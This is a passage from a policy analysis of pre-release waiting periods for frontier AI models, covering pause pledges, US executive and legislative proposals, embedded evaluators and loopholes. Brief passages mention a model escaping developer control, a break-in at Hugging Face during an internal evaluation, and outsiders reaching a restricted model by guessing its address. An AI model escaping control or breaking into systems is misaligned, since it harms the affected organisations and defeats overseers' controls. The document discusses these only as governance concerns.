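Each developer could have ended its own delay at any time. In the supplier example, this would be like letting the team that wants to make the payment write the review rules, apply them and override the review. The delays could still have been genuine. OpenAI reports that meeting the new requirements was very costly and delayed its research, and it gave up a planned release after its own tests. But outsiders can't tell in advance whether the next delay will last if it becomes more expensive.

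### Pledges to pause

A pledge made in advance is supposed to settle that doubt. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to stop developing more powerful models if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

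The main argument for this flexibility is that a pause by one careful developer may achieve little. Its competitors would continue, less careful companies would gain customers and influence, and the public would face much the same dangers a few months later. A fixed pledge can also become outdated, because the people who wrote it could not know which tests would matter.

The objection is that the exception covers most of the cases in which anyone would want a pledge. Several developers are usually close together, so few have a significant lead. If each company waits only when its rivals are behind, none waits, even if all would prefer that everyone did. Under the exception, a competitor can end Anthropic's obligation by catching up.

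Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a joint slowdown in an essay on 12 September. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if used for alignment research. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea two days later and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

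On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Agreeing to let others check their work does not commit the companies to wait. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* objects that the companies still largely control what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

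### Government review before release

The US government can test some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, and that the final order cut the period to 30.

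Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this review works. In September, a group of organizations asked Trump to publish the framework and criticized the use of a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The merger agencies, by contrast, must publish every decision to end a waiting period early. Some secrecy is justified because test results could show attackers what a model can do, but this does not justify hiding who reviews a model or what happens when the 30 days end.

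State laws have focused on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies three state laws for developers of the most advanced models and notes that a draft federal bill could have overridden all three. As of early December 2026, no US law appeared to require a general waiting period before a developer releases a model.

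Export controls may be a partial exception. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. If this is accurate, Anthropic would need explicit approval before sending those models abroad, but not before releasing them in the United States.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to hold a model back.

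| Proposal | Power | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews a model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer may release the model |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The commerce secretary may suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Development continues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security may order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | The system stays in use |
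| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department may ask a federal judge to halt a model | The developer may release the model |
| Senate bill S. 2938 | The Department of Energy runs an evaluation programme | The developer may not release the model until it complies with the programme |

The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, is closest to the rule for drug trials. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline. They would also have to resubmit models after substantial modifications. If models arrived faster than the NSA could review them, some would be released without a completed review, so the bill's protection depends heavily on the NSA having enough staff.

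Anthropic's draft is closer to the rule for mergers, because the government would have to go before a judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These limits protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the government would have to prove its case about a model that the developer knows far better. S. 2938 (text on congress.wiki) instead puts the burden on the developer, forbidding release until it complies, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

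If the penalty for ignoring a legally required delay is a daily fine, a developer can choose to pay it instead of waiting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that earn at least $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. The bill's ordinary maximum fine of $2 million a day is more than a system at that threshold earns. For a system earning $5 billion a year, or nearly $14 million a day, the ordinary fine would be a tolerable expense, but the $20 million a day for defying an emergency order would not.

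None of these proposals is law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author, and that the new version would override only weaker state laws. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for legislation in several areas but considers the scope and timing uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

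### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay, Amodei also proposed that developers let outside evaluators work in their offices, with access similar to an employee's. In October, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received such access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists company laptops, office space and internal tools as part of the arrangement. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

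OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Embedded evaluators can see problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that the danger depends partly on the company's procedures. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its point.

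Embedding evaluators does not by itself delay a release. METR reportedly has rights to access and publication, but not to veto a release. A critical report may still persuade a company to wait if it appears before the release, particularly if customers or legislators read it. Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security director Jacob Krell warns that keeping up with internal documents will take most of their capacity.

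An evaluator who depends on the developer has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside review, evaluators also need the company's permission to publish. To make evaluators more independent, their pay should come from a source the developer does not control, their access should last for a set term so that the developer can't end it after a bad report, and their right to publish should be guaranteed. If their review is meant to delay a release, the rules should also forbid the release until they have finished.

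### When the wait covers the wrong thing

A wait before release does not prevent harm from a model that the company's own staff and agents are already using. The break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Act would cover only systems offered to others and would exclude incidents during structured testing, so it might not apply to a similar break-in. The wait has to start before the model is first used internally with tools, as OpenAI's new evaluations for Astra do. For some models, it has to start before the next stage of training.

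Developers can also avoid a wait by putting a model in a category that doesn't require one. If review begins at the Critical level and the developer does the rating, it can rate a model just below Critical and release it without review. Developers have similar discretion if the law applies after "substantial modifications" and they decide what is substantial. Several small upgrades could together change a model as much as one large upgrade, just as an agent could split a large payment into small ones. A safer rule would measure the total change since the last review, leave the rating to someone outside the company, and treat a model as above the threshold when nobody can rule that out.

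Thresholds based on money also have gaps. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if its operator had earned $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this rule would exempt every new system in its first year, however capable.

Restricted access can fail too. According to the blog post on GPT-6 Astra, a group on Discord, a chat service, reached Mythos by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits, with the help of a contractor's access. Anthropic could shut out such users once it noticed them, but if a model's weights were copied, the developer could no longer withhold the model from anyone who had a copy. OpenAI now encrypts the saved versions of Astra and restricts who can use them, which addresses this danger as long as the keys don't leak too.

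Even if a developer keeps to its waiting period, the delay loses much of its usefulness if a competitor releases a similar model before it ends. Suppose a developer waits 30 days and a competitor releases a similar model on day 10. Attackers can use the competitor's model for the remaining 20 days, while defenders who rely on the first developer are still waiting. The first developer could give defenders early access, as Project Glasswing did, so that they can repair flaws before anyone releases such a model. It could also promise to wait only if named competitors do the same, with evaluators inside each company to confirm that they are waiting. A law could require all developers in one country to wait without such an agreement, but a developer abroad could still release first.
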